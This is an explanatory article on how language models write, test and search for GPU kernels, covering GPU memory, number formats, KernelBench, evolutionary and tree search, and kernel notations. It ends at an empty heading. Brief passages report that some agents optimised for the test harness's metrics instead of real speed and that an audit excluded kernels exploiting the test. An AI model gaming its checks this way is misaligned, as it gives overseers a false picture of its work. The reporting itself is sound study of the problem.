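# AI-Generated GPU Kernels: How They Are Written, Tested and Put into Production

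## GPU kernels and the task set to the AI

A GPU kernel is a program that runs in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or a few operations combined. Training an AI model or running it for users means launching very large numbers of kernels, so their speed largely determines how much hardware, time and electricity AI needs.

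Until recently, specialists wrote the important kernels by hand and compilers produced many of the rest. Language models now write kernels too. The AI system usually starts from a reference implementation, a trusted version of the operation that is usually written with the Python library PyTorch, and writes a kernel to replace it. A test harness, the code that runs the experiment, then compiles the kernel, compares its output with the reference output, and times it against a baseline, the existing implementation that the new kernel has to beat. People report the result as a speedup, the baseline time divided by the kernel time. A speedup of 2× means the kernel takes half as long as the baseline, and anything below 1× means it is slower.

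Judging such a number takes some knowledge of what a GPU spends its time on.

### One layer, step by step

Take one layer of a neural network. It multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a bias b (one learned number per column), and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero:

Y = max(0, XW + b)

Let X hold a batch of 512 inputs with 1,024 numbers each, and let W have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. The output Y then has 512 × 4,096 entries, about 2.1 million. Each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes.

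The main program runs on an ordinary processor, the CPU, and launches the kernel on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a launch as starting many threads, often millions, which all run the same code. Each thread uses its own index to work out which data to handle. Threads come in blocks of equal size, and the blocks of one launch form a grid. The GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100, the data-centre chip of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, has 132 SMs in its main version, according to NVIDIA (2022). Each block runs on a single SM, where its threads can exchange data and wait for one another. Blocks may run in any order, so a block cannot rely on another block's result. Inside a block, the threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and a warp executes one instruction at a time for all its threads. If half of them take a different branch of an "if", that half waits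 while the others run.

The simplest kernel for the multiplication gives each entry of Y its own thread. The thread reads one row of X and one column of W, 2,048 numbers in all, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products. The result is correct, but the kernel is slow. Its 2.1 million threads request 8.6 gigabytes of data in total, although X and W occupy only 9.4 megabytes. Caches serve many of the repeated reads, but the arithmetic units still spend most of their time waiting for data.

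A better kernel has to use the GPU's memory levels deliberately. Main GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory, is large and comparatively slow. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's specifications. Each SM also has a small, fast shared memory that all threads of a block can use, and registers that hold each thread's private values. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* lists 228 kilobytes of shared memory and 65,536 32-bit registers per SM on the H100, with a limit of 255 registers per thread. A 50-megabyte cache called L2, which the hardware manages automatically, sits between main memory and the SMs.

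The standard technique is tiling. Each block computes a square tile of Y, say 128 × 128 entries. It copies a 128 × 64 piece of X and a 64 × 128 piece of W into shared memory, 16 kilobytes each, multiplies the two pieces, and adds the products to running totals in registers. It then repeats this with the next pair of pieces, covering all 1,024 columns of X in sixteen rounds. Each number copied into shared memory is used in 128 multiplications instead of one, so the blocks request 67 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the simple kernel's threads.

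The tile size is a compromise. Tiles of 128 × 128 divide Y into 128 blocks, which suits a chip with 132 SMs. Each block's 32-bit running totals fill a quarter of an SM's registers. Larger tiles would reuse data better but need more registers and leave more SMs without a block. Much of kernel writing involves trade-offs like this, and the best setting depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip.

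The matrix multiplication should run on the tensor cores, units inside each SM that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. Other work, including adding the bias and applying the ReLU, runs on the SM's ordinary cores. Tensor cores are so much faster at multiplying matrices that a large 16-bit multiplication is unlikely to be competitive without them.

### Number formats

The speed of the tensor cores depends on the number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent, which determines how large or small it can be, and a mantissa, which determines its precision. Formats with fewer bits require moving less data and allow more operations per second, but they round more coarsely.

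| Format | Bits in memory | Exponent / mantissa bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | H100 peak, trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 / 23 | 0.0000001 | 67 (ordinary cores) |
| TF32 | 32 | 8 / 10 | 0.001 | 495 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 / 10 | 0.001 | 989 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 0.008 | 989 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 / 3 | 0.125 | 1,979 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 / 2 | 0.25 | 1,979 |

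The table's peak rates come from NVIDIA's specifications, but the tensor-core rates are halved. NVIDIA lists those rates for sparse matrices, in which a fixed pattern of entries is zero and the hardware skips them. The peak rate for ordinary dense matrices is half as high. A claim about "percent of peak" could use either rate, so checking it requires knowing which one was used.

Unlike the other formats, TF32 leaves the numbers in memory as 32-bit values, and the tensor cores round them to a 10-bit mantissa just before multiplying. Turning it on raises the maximum speed of a 32-bit matrix multiplication about sevenfold but keeps only about three decimal digits of each input. A comparison between a TF32 kernel and a true FP32 baseline therefore combines the effects of better code and faster, less precise arithmetic.

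Rounding is also why a harness cannot require identical outputs. In FP32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A parallel kernel adds its products in a different order from the reference, so its output will usually differ in the last digits even when the kernel is correct. The harness therefore accepts any output within a tolerance, a permitted numerical difference from the reference.

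### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

A kernel must move its data and do its arithmetic, and a good one does both at once. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* turns this into a simple model. The memory time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth, and the arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the chip's arithmetic rate. If the two overlap fully, the kernel takes as long as the longer one. Arithmetic is the limit when

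operations ÷ bytes > arithmetic rate ÷ memory bandwidth

The left side is the arithmetic intensity of the work, in operations per byte. The right side is a threshold that depends on the chip. Work with an intensity above the threshold is compute-bound, and work below it is memory-bound.

For the example layer, the matrix multiplication takes 2 × 512 × 1,024 × 4,096 operations (one multiplication and one addition for each pair of numbers), or 4.3 billion. Reading X and W once and writing Y once moves 13.6 million bytes. The intensity is therefore 315 operations per byte, which matches the guide's figure for a layer of this size. The H100's threshold in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. The layer is narrowly compute-bound, since its arithmetic takes 4.3 microseconds and its data movement takes 4.1 microseconds.

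If the batch shrinks from 512 inputs to one, as can happen when a model answers a single user, the kernel must still read all of W but uses each weight only once, and the intensity falls to 1 operation per byte. The layer is then heavily memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, but storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would nearly halve the time. ReLU by itself has an even lower intensity, 0.25 operations per byte, because it reads two bytes and writes two for each comparison.

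The longer of the two times is also called the speed-of-light bound. It is the shortest time in which the chip could do the required arithmetic and data movement, so it can be used to check quickly whether a kernel's measured time is plausible. A kernel that seems to finish the batch of 512 in 2 microseconds on an H100, in 16-bit arithmetic, has not done the work, because that time is below the bound.

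The model assumes that the kernel touches each byte of input only once and that there is enough parallel work to keep every SM busy. A kernel with too few threads hits a third limit, latency, and most of the chip sits idle. NVIDIA calls the analysis a first-order approximation. For more accuracy, it recommends a profiler, which records what the hardware did during a run.

The threshold also differs between chips. The H100's predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second with about 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which puts its threshold near 153. Work with an intensity of 200 is therefore compute-bound on the A100 but memory-bound on the H100. The cloud company Modal's table of these thresholds for NVIDIA's data-centre chips shows that the highest one has risen with each generation, from Ampere (the A100's generation) to Hopper to Blackwell.

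### Why fusion saves time

Suppose three separate kernels carry out the example layer. The first multiplies the matrices and writes the 4.2-megabyte result to main memory. The second reads it back, adds the bias and writes it out again. The third reads that result, applies ReLU and writes the output. Together, the second and third kernels do about a thousandth of the layer's arithmetic, but they move 16.8 megabytes, which takes 5 microseconds at full bandwidth and increases the layer's total time from 4.3 microseconds to about 9.3.

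Fusion joins the operations in one kernel. When a block has finished its tile, the totals are still in its registers. The block adds the bias there, replaces negative values with zero, rounds to 16 bits and writes the tile once, which avoids moving the extra 16.8 megabytes.

On a real H100, the saving would probably differ from this estimate. The intermediate result fits in the L2 cache, so some of the traffic would not reach main memory even without fusion, and fusion would save less. But fusion also removes two launches, each of which takes a fixed amount of time, and this would add to the saving. With a batch of 8,192, the intermediate result would grow to 67 megabytes and overflow the cache, so the estimate would be more accurate.

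### CUDA, Triton, libraries and PyTorch

Programmers can write such a kernel in several ways. One is to use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, where most people write kernels in an extension of C++. CUDA exposes nearly all the details of the hardware, and the programmer has to manage them. According to OpenAI, this work includes grouping memory transfers into large transactions, placing data in shared memory by hand before reusing it, and carefully dividing and scheduling the computation.

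Triton, a language and compiler, takes over part of this work. Tillet, Kung and Cox introduced it in *Triton* to let researchers express new operations with little loss of performance. The programmer describes what a whole block does with tiles of data, and the compiler assigns the work to threads. Triton also compiles for chips from makers other than NVIDIA. NVIDIA has since added its own tile-based model to CUDA, alongside the older thread-by-thread one.

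For common operations, most programmers call a vendor library instead of writing a kernel. NVIDIA's cuBLAS provides matrix multiplication, and cuDNN provides convolutions and other neural-network operations. Specialists have tuned these libraries for years, and much of their source code is closed.

PyTorch, which sits above all this, runs operations one at a time in its default eager mode and calls a library kernel for each, so the example layer might take two or three launches. The alternative, torch.compile, analyses the operations as a graph, applies fixed rules to fuse and rearrange them, and generates code for the result. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that torch.compile was generally faster than eager mode, and so the harder baseline to beat, on sequences of operations and on whole networks. It was sometimes slower on single small operations, because it adds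 a little overhead to every run.

### Why there are never enough kernels

Writing a fast kernel requires knowledge of both the algorithm and the particular chip. According to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), implementations are often so closely tied to one architecture and workload that they are hard to reuse on others. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that each version of a kernel takes two to eight weeks of expert work per hardware platform, and that new chip generations arrive every 12 to 18 months. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton alone. At two weeks each, moving them all to a new chip would take about 300 person-years. That surely overstates the need, since many kernels would run acceptably with little change, but it helps explain why a company would want to automate the work.

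Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word in a text to the others, shows how much work a new chip can require. Transformers, the networks built around attention, date from 2017, and FlashAttention, the first fused kernel to run it efficiently, came out in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues report that FlashAttention's second version lost 47% of its hardware utilisation when moved from the A100 to the H100. A version designed for the H100 came two years after the chip's release. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Ask, Don't Equip* that kernels of this class still take expert teams months per architecture.

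Blackwell then required another redesign. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues attribute this to uneven improvements in the hardware. According to the project's *FlashAttention-4* post on tridao.me, tensor-core throughput in BF16 rose from 1,000 to 2,250 trillion operations per second between the H100 and its Blackwell successor, the B200, while the number of units that compute exponentials and the bandwidth of shared memory stayed the same. Attention computes many exponentials between two matrix multiplications, so once the multiplications became much faster, the exponentials limited the speed of the forward computation. The new kernel therefore calculates some of them with a polynomial, on multiply-add units that would otherwise be idle. Tuning the old kernel's settings would not have produced that change. Even a single generation can need more than one design, since,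 according to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell cards cannot make full use of the data-centre version.

New models also create demand for kernels. An operation that no library covers runs poorly until somebody writes a kernel for it, so a promising idea may look slow only because it lacks one. Sometimes a missing kernel prevents deployment outright. Meta's advertising models use over 200 data-preparation operations, most of which need little computation. KernelEvolve explains that if a chip lacks a kernel for just one of them, the preparation has to move to separate CPU servers. In one production case, the slowest 1% of requests then took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 without the separate servers.

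Language models have few examples of GPU kernels to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues report that CUDA makes up 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of source code that many models have trained on. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) points out that the best kernels are mostly proprietary. Models can also learn from compiler-generated code, but only what the compiler already does. But a computer can check a kernel automatically by running and timing it, which gives quicker feedback than most other kinds of expert writing offer.

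### What a faster kernel saves

A kernel is one part of a program, and its speedup is not the program's speedup. Let f be the share of the program's running time that the kernel takes up, and s the kernel's speedup. Set the old running time to 1. The kernel used to take f and now takes f/s, while everything else still takes 1 − f. The share of time saved is

time saved = f(1 − 1/s)

and the speedup of the whole program is 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s), a result known as Amdahl's law.

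A hypothetical program that serves a language model spends 60% of its running time on matrix multiplication and 10% on normalisation, a step that rescales numbers between layers. One AI system produces a normalisation kernel with a speedup of 5×, which saves 0.10 × (1 − 1/5), or 8% of the running time. A second system speeds up the matrix multiplications by only 1.2×, but this saves 0.60 × (1 − 1/1.2), or 10%. The smaller speedup saves more time because matrix multiplication takes up more of the running time. No normalisation kernel, however fast, could save more than 10%.

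TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* applies Amdahl's law to moving work from a CPU to a GPU. If 90% of a program is accelerated, the whole program can run no more than ten times faster. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* recommends estimating this limit at the start of a project, before anyone writes code. The automated system in *AutoKernel* (2026) also applies the law at the start, to decide which kernel to work on first.

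The formula assumes that the kernel does not overlap with other work and that replacing it leaves the rest of the program unchanged. It also requires f to be measured on the program as people actually run it. Announcements of kernel speedups often omit f, so readers cannot tell whether a 5× kernel speedup matters.

### KernelBench

In February 2025 Ouyang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that gave the young field a common yardstick. The tasks form three levels:

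- **Level 1** has 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one convolution. The PyTorch version often calls a closed library kernel, so the baseline can be very strong.
- **Level 2** has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse. The example layer above would belong here.
- **Level 3** has 50 complete networks, among them the image classifier AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT.

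In each task the language model receives a short PyTorch program. A class named `Model` holds the reference implementation, and two functions generate inputs with fixed shapes and random values. One Level 1 task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, an awkward shape for a general-purpose kernel. The language model returns a class named `ModelNew` that should compute the same result faster. The language model chooses which operations to replace and how, and may leave some to PyTorch. In the original experiments it wrote CUDA code inside the Python file.

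The harness then runs both classes on five sets of random inputs and compares the results. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post gives the absolute and relative tolerances as 0.01, which it describes as generous, to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. The lab also fixed the shapes deliberately because it wanted specialised kernels that are cheap to produce. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on 100, and the verdicts agreed every time: 50 kernels passed every trial, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every trial. This is decent evidence that more inputs of the same kind would catch few additional errors, but it doesn't show what other kinds of input would catch. Other researchers later tightened the check.

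The harness runs each version three times to warm up, then times another 100 runs with the GPU's own timers and takes the mean. All the main results come from one type of GPU, NVIDIA's L40S.

To rank language models on correctness and speed together, Ouyang and colleagues introduced a metric called fast_p. It is the share of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

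fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks i with a correct kernel and speedup_i > p)

Here N is the number of tasks. If a model produces correct solutions for 40 out of 100 tasks, with 12 of them faster than the baseline and 3 more than twice as fast, then fast_0 is 40%, fast_1 is 12% and fast_2 is 3%. Because the metric counts tasks, one very large speedup cannot raise the score the way it would raise an average. The metric also gives every task equal weight, however much time its operation takes in real programs.

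The first scores were low. The table gives fast_1 for a single attempt per task, measured against eager mode and then against torch.compile.

| Model | Eager: Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | torch.compile: Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
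| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that reason at length before answering, o1 and R1, did best overall, mainly because more of their code compiled and ran. Once a kernel ran, all the models had similar trouble getting the right values. On Level 1, R1's score tripled for the same kernels when the baseline was torch.compile, because torch.compile adds overhead to small operations. Scores also depended on the chip. R1's Level 2 score was 36% on the L40S and 47% on another NVIDIA card, the A10G.

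Most of the correct kernels on Levels 1 and 3 were slower than PyTorch. R1 tried to use tensor cores in about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, and most of those attempts failed to compile. The largest speedup, 13×, came on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The reference code builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros, and does an ordinary matrix multiplication, while the generated kernel just scales each row. This is a real improvement on the reference, but it is weak evidence of skill with GPUs because a PyTorch programmer could have gotten much of the speedup by changing one line.

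When R1 could revise its kernel over ten rounds using compiler errors, test results and profiler output, its scores against eager mode rose considerably, to 43%, 72% and 18% on the three levels.

Scores have since risen much further, and the KernelEvolve team reports correct kernels for all 250 tasks. Engineers dispute what these scores mean, partly because the tasks use fixed shapes, while inputs in real services vary. Another reason, noted in Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, is that some agents have optimised for the harness's metrics instead of actual speed.

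## Generating kernels by prompting and search

Most systems that write kernels have an existing language model make many attempts and use the harness to pick out the good ones. Feedback between attempts can help a great deal, as it did for DeepSeek R1 on KernelBench. The systems differ in what the model is given before each attempt, which attempts run on a GPU, which earlier kernels the next attempts build on, and what language the model writes in.

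### One attempt

The prompt gives the language model the reference implementation, the input shapes, the number formats and the target chip. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) collects this information automatically. It runs a PyTorch model on example inputs and records the shapes, number formats and memory layouts used in each supported operation.

The model answers with code. If the code does not compile or the kernel crashes, the harness sends the error message back to the model. Otherwise it tests and times the kernel, and often profiles it too. The next prompt contains the kernel and these results. For the layer in the previous section, a first attempt might give each output entry its own thread. The profiler would show idle tensor cores, and the model could then rewrite the multiplication in tiles.

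In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) use an extra model call to summarise each compiler error before the next attempt, because the errors can run to pages. With this addition, their system at the company Sakana AI produced working CUDA for 95% of the Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. Separate attempts without feedback did worse on the same computing budget.

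Most of the search time goes to compiling and testing kernels. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, timed a run of 40 attempts on one task at NVIDIA. Compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time, and calls to the language model took the other 21%. The split will vary with the model and the task, but a search that avoids hopeless candidates saves GPU time as well as tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for.

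### Sampling, refining and branching

The simplest search is independent sampling: give the model the same prompt many times and keep the fastest correct kernel. All attempts can run in parallel, and a bad idea in one doesn't affect the others. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good kernel, 40 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one. Sampling therefore works well when a single attempt has a fair chance of success, but poorly when a good kernel needs several separate discoveries. If it needs three, each with a 5% chance of turning up in any attempt, the chance of a single attempt making all three is 1 in 8,000. A search that finds them one after another, and keeps each once found, needs 60 attempts on average.

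Serial refinement is a search of this kind, in which the model repeatedly edits its latest kernel after seeing the result. The estimate of 60 attempts assumes that the starting design can lead to a fast kernel. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) argue in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* that it often cannot. In their experience at Stanford, models in a serial loop keep trying the same few kinds of change or refining a design that cannot become fast.

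They made two changes to the loop. First, the model sees the ideas already tried and proposes optimisations in plain language before writing code. Second, it writes several implementations of each idea, and the next round starts from the fastest kernels and good ones saved from earlier rounds. They ran this search for five rounds on ten Level 1 problems, using OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and enlarged the inputs so that launch overhead would not distort the times.

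In May 2025 they published five of the kernels, with timings from an L40S GPU. The speedups over PyTorch were 4.84× for layer normalisation, 1.80× for a convolution, 1.12× for softmax and 1.01× for a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A fused kernel for convolution, ReLU and pooling ran 2.90× as fast as eager mode and 1.89× as fast as torch.compile.

These results were impressive for mid-2025, but the comparison favoured the generated kernels. PyTorch computed in FP32, while the tolerance of 0.01 allowed the model to use less precise arithmetic. The convolution, for which the Stanford team published the successive rounds, shows how much this mattered:

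| Round | Main idea | Time (PyTorch: 1.41 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct CUDA version | 7.02 ms |
| 1 | Load fixed data through the read-only cache | 7.54 ms |
| 2 | Convert to an FP16 matrix multiplication on tensor cores | 3.46 ms |
| 3 | Overlap loading with arithmetic | 3.67 ms |
| 4 | Restart from an existing matrix-multiplication kernel | 3.46 ms |
| 5 | Compute index values once and reuse them | 1.91 ms |
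| 6 | Do the same for a second set of indices | 1.37 ms |

The largest early gain came with the switch to FP16. In round 4, the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a good kernel from an earlier run. Most of the best kernels for the ten problems first appeared in round 4 or 5, so more rounds would probably have improved the results.

### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps an archive of kernels and asks the model for new ones based on several of the old. Meta and Google use versions of it. Lange and colleagues describe Sakana AI's version, published in September 2025, in enough detail to follow a complete round:

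1. The archive starts with one working kernel, a direct translation of the PyTorch code.
2. A group of models (o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1) writes eight proposals. Each prompt shows up to five correct earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The prompts also contain general suggestions, such as changing the block size, to keep the proposals from being too similar.
3. Three verifiers read each proposal. A verifier is a language model with a specialised prompt, and it votes yes or no on a single question: whether the code will compile, whether its memory accesses are valid, or whether its numerical results will be right.
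4. The four proposals with the most votes run on H100 GPUs. The harness tests, times and profiles them and adds the results to the archive.

After a set number of rounds, the system returns the fastest correct kernel.

The ordering in step 2 is meant to help the model identify which changes made earlier kernels faster and make further changes of that kind. In tests on four tasks, prompts with five sorted kernels gave more consistent improvement than prompts with the single best kernel or ten random ones. Using more models and adding summaries of the profiler's output also helped.

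The compilation verifier was right 82% of the time, the memory verifier 80% and the numerical verifier 73%. Lange and colleagues tuned each verifier on only 30 kernels, so these figures are uncertain by about seven points. Half the kernels were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The prompts remained accurate on roughly 20 kernels not used in the tuning.

That accuracy is good enough for choosing which kernels to test, though far too low for approving them. A verifier's mistake can waste a GPU run or discard a good kernel, but it cannot get a wrong kernel accepted, because the harness still runs its own test. With the verifiers, the share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes, the computations that produce a network's output. In a round with four GPU runs, that means about 3.3 valid kernels instead of 2.5.

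The resulting kernels ran up to 2.5× as fast as eager mode in the forward pass. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights during training. Generating one kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs. The search optimised each kernel for one input shape. The kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer lost speed on other shapes, while the kernel for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

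More search brings more chances to find a flaw in the test, so results that improve with the number of attempts are informative only if the tasks and tests are sound. Sakana had learned this from an earlier version of the system, and had to correct its claims about that version. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied automated kernel writing in February 2025. According to Lange and colleagues, it judged about 40 KernelBench tasks to be flawed, some because the reference code was needlessly slow and others because the outputs were too small for the test to catch errors.

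An archive of good kernels also does little to stop a model from repeating its mistakes. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) turn failures into restrictions, and the control program rejects or repairs later candidates that violate them. They used the method to move two functions of Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, from CPU to GPU. The share of candidates that passed the correctness checks rose from 55% to 90%. The speedups of 13.8× and 23.5× over CPU code mostly reflect the change of hardware. For one function, the generated code processed 14.9% more per second than an expert's GPU version, which is a better measure of the search.

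### Tree search

In the Stanford convolution, rounds 1 and 3 both produced a slower kernel than the round before. Some changes make a kernel faster only after further changes, and a search that always drops the slower candidates will miss them. Brodsky and colleagues make this argument against serial refinement and beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising candidates. Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps every correct kernel in a tree, with each kernel's revisions as its children, and can return to any of them.

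To choose where to continue, it starts at the root and moves down, at each step taking the child with the lowest score:

score = L − C × √(ln N_parent ÷ N_child)

L is the shortest running time found in the child's branch, the two N's are the numbers of times the search has visited the parent and the child, and C is a constant, set to 1. The subtracted term is large for children with few visits, so the search regularly tries branches it has rarely visited. For example, if a parent has 20 visits, a child with a best time of 1.2 milliseconds after 8 visits scores 0.59, and a child with a best time of 1.6 milliseconds after 2 visits scores 0.38. The search continues from the second child because its score is lower, even though its kernel is slower.

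The formula subtracts a number without units from a time, so its results depend on the unit of time used. If the times were in microseconds, the scores would be about 1,199 and 1,599, and the search would almost never leave the fastest branch. Dividing each time by the baseline time would avoid the problem.

A separate rule limits how many children each kernel can have. A kernel visited N times can gain another child only while it has at most N^α children, where α falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over the first 1,000 visits to the root. In a search of 50 iterations, this allows about seven direct revisions of the first kernel.

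Brodsky and colleagues ran 50 iterations per kernel on NVIDIA's small GB10 chip and obtained 14 kernels across four models that were faster than eager mode. The best speedup in each model ranged from 1.52× for a pooling operation in ResNet-50 to 2.83× for softmax in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. These results show that the system works, but not that tree search was the reason, since serial refinement with the same kernel-writing model and budget might have done as well. Most search methods lack this kind of comparison because nearly every team changes the model, the prompts, the tasks and the search at once.

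Newer systems leave more of the search to the model. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. AVO replaces the fixed rules for producing variants with coding agents that decide how to change a kernel. K-Search has a model plan the search separately from writing the code.

### The choice of language

A model that writes raw CUDA can control almost every detail of a kernel but must get them right, whereas Triton leaves many of them to its compiler. Apache TVM, an open-source machine learning compiler project, argued in June 2026 that hiding such details works well for mature kernels on mature hardware. On new chips, the hidden decisions are often the ones that matter. For example, the fastest kernels give different warps different jobs, so that some only load data while others start the multiplications. Ye and colleagues point out that a model writing Triton cannot specify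 this.

In March 2026, Hari and colleagues tested an intermediate approach, a notation called µCUTLASS. CUTLASS itself is NVIDIA's open-source library of C++ templates for fast matrix multiplication and convolution. It has hundreds of parameters, many of which are incompatible with one another. µCUTLASS exposes only the choices that greatly affect speed, such as tile shape, number format and scheduling. For the example layer, a model would name the matrix multiplication, choose a tile shape and append the bias and the ReLU. A complete kernel usually takes 10 to 20 lines. A compiler checks the description, gives the reason if a combination is invalid, and generates the C++ code. The grammar is about 170 lines, short enough for the model to learn from the prompt.

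They selected 59 KernelBench tasks with operations common in language models and allowed 40 attempts per task on an H100. The table shows the speedup over PyTorch as a geometric mean, in which a 2× and a 0.5× result cancel out. The table excludes kernels that an audit found to be exploiting the test.

| Model | Ordinary CUDA or CUTLASS code | µCUTLASS | µCUTLASS with speed-of-light guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
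| GPT-5-mini | 0.40× | 1.27× | 1.56× |
| GPT-5 | 0.86× | 1.69× | 2.07× |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04× | 2.85× | about 2.65× |

GPT-5-mini's ordinary kernels passed the test on 52 tasks but were faster than PyTorch on only 13. The notation helped this model most and GPT-5.2 least, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from preventing mistakes that a stronger model makes less often. The tasks specify FP32 inputs and outputs, but the models could compute in lower precision, so the absolute speedups again combine better code with faster, lower-precision arithmetic. The comparison between columns is more reliable because the same rules applied to every column.

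In August 2026, Ye and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested whether a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would still benefit from such a notation. Theirs, CAKE IR, is lower-level than µCUTLASS. The model declares the memory buffers, the job of each warp and the points where warps wait for one another, and the compiler works out addresses and other details. Before the program runs, the compiler checks it for errors such as unsafe memory use or missing synchronisation, which might make an ordinary GPU program hang, and reports where they are.

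The test used one kernel from k-means, a method that sorts data points into clusters. The kernel finds the nearest cluster centre for each point. The model had no access to existing low-level implementations and could use 80 million tokens per run. Over three runs with each language, the median speedup over a tuned Triton kernel was 1.14× with CAKE IR (range 1.04× to 1.21×) and 0.93× with direct CUDA and PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language (range 0.85× to 1.15×). The runs with CAKE IR also took about half as long. These results are encouraging, but the ranges overlap, and the test covered a single kernel and was run by the notation's own designers.

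On CPU kernels, the effect of a structured notation varied by model. In *The Canonical Parallel Form as a Substrate for Parallelizing Compilers* (2026), three open-weight models optimised 40 kernels, either from ordinary C or from a version rewritten in a regular form. Starting from the rewritten version made GPT-OSS-120B's kernels 1.25× as fast, but made no clear difference to the speed of the other two models' kernels. On a typical kernel, it cut Qwen3.8-27B's token use by 63% and raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 51%. It is therefore worth testing a notation with the model that will use it.

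### Steering the search and stopping it

The speed-of-light bound gives a search something that a profiler cannot, an estimate of how much improvement is still possible. Hari and colleagues divide the best time so far by the bound to get a gap, g. The model then proposes several ideas, estimates the speedup S of each, and scores two risks, that the idea will be hard to implement and that it will not help. The system ranks the ideas by

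S^(1 + max(0, log₁₀(g/5))) ÷ (implementation risk × performance risk)

Suppose a safe idea has an expected speedup of 1.3× and both risks at 1, while an ambitious one has an expected speedup of 3× and both risks at 2. If the best kernel takes four times the bound, the exponent is 1 and the safe idea ranks first, scoring 1.3 against 0.75. If the kernel takes fifty times the bound, the exponent is 2 and the ambitious idea ranks first, scoring 2.25 against 1.7.

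This guidance helped GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 but did not improve GPT-5.2's results with µCUTLASS. Removing any single part of the guidance procedure also made little difference when GPT-5.2 wrote ordinary code. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, apparently planned well enough without the guidance.

Two stopping rules reduce the number of tokens used across a set of tasks. Both end work on a task only once the kernel is faster than PyTorch. One also requires the kernel to be within a chosen margin of the bound, and the other requires that the last few attempts have brought no improvement. Depending on the model and setup, the rules saved 19–43% of tokens and kept at least 95% of the mean speedup. In the best case, they saved 43% of tokens and kept 96% of the speedup, which gave 1.68 times as much speedup per token as working without them.

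Token savings and speed depend heavily on the settings. For GPT-5.2 with both aids, stopping once a kernel was within 25% of the bound saved 15% of tokens with almost no loss of speed. A more aggressive setting, which stopped within 100% of the bound or after four attempts without progress, saved 61% but kept only 85% of the speedup. Hari and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying finished runs and chose the best settings after seeing the results, so the savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

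### Results from the second half of 2026

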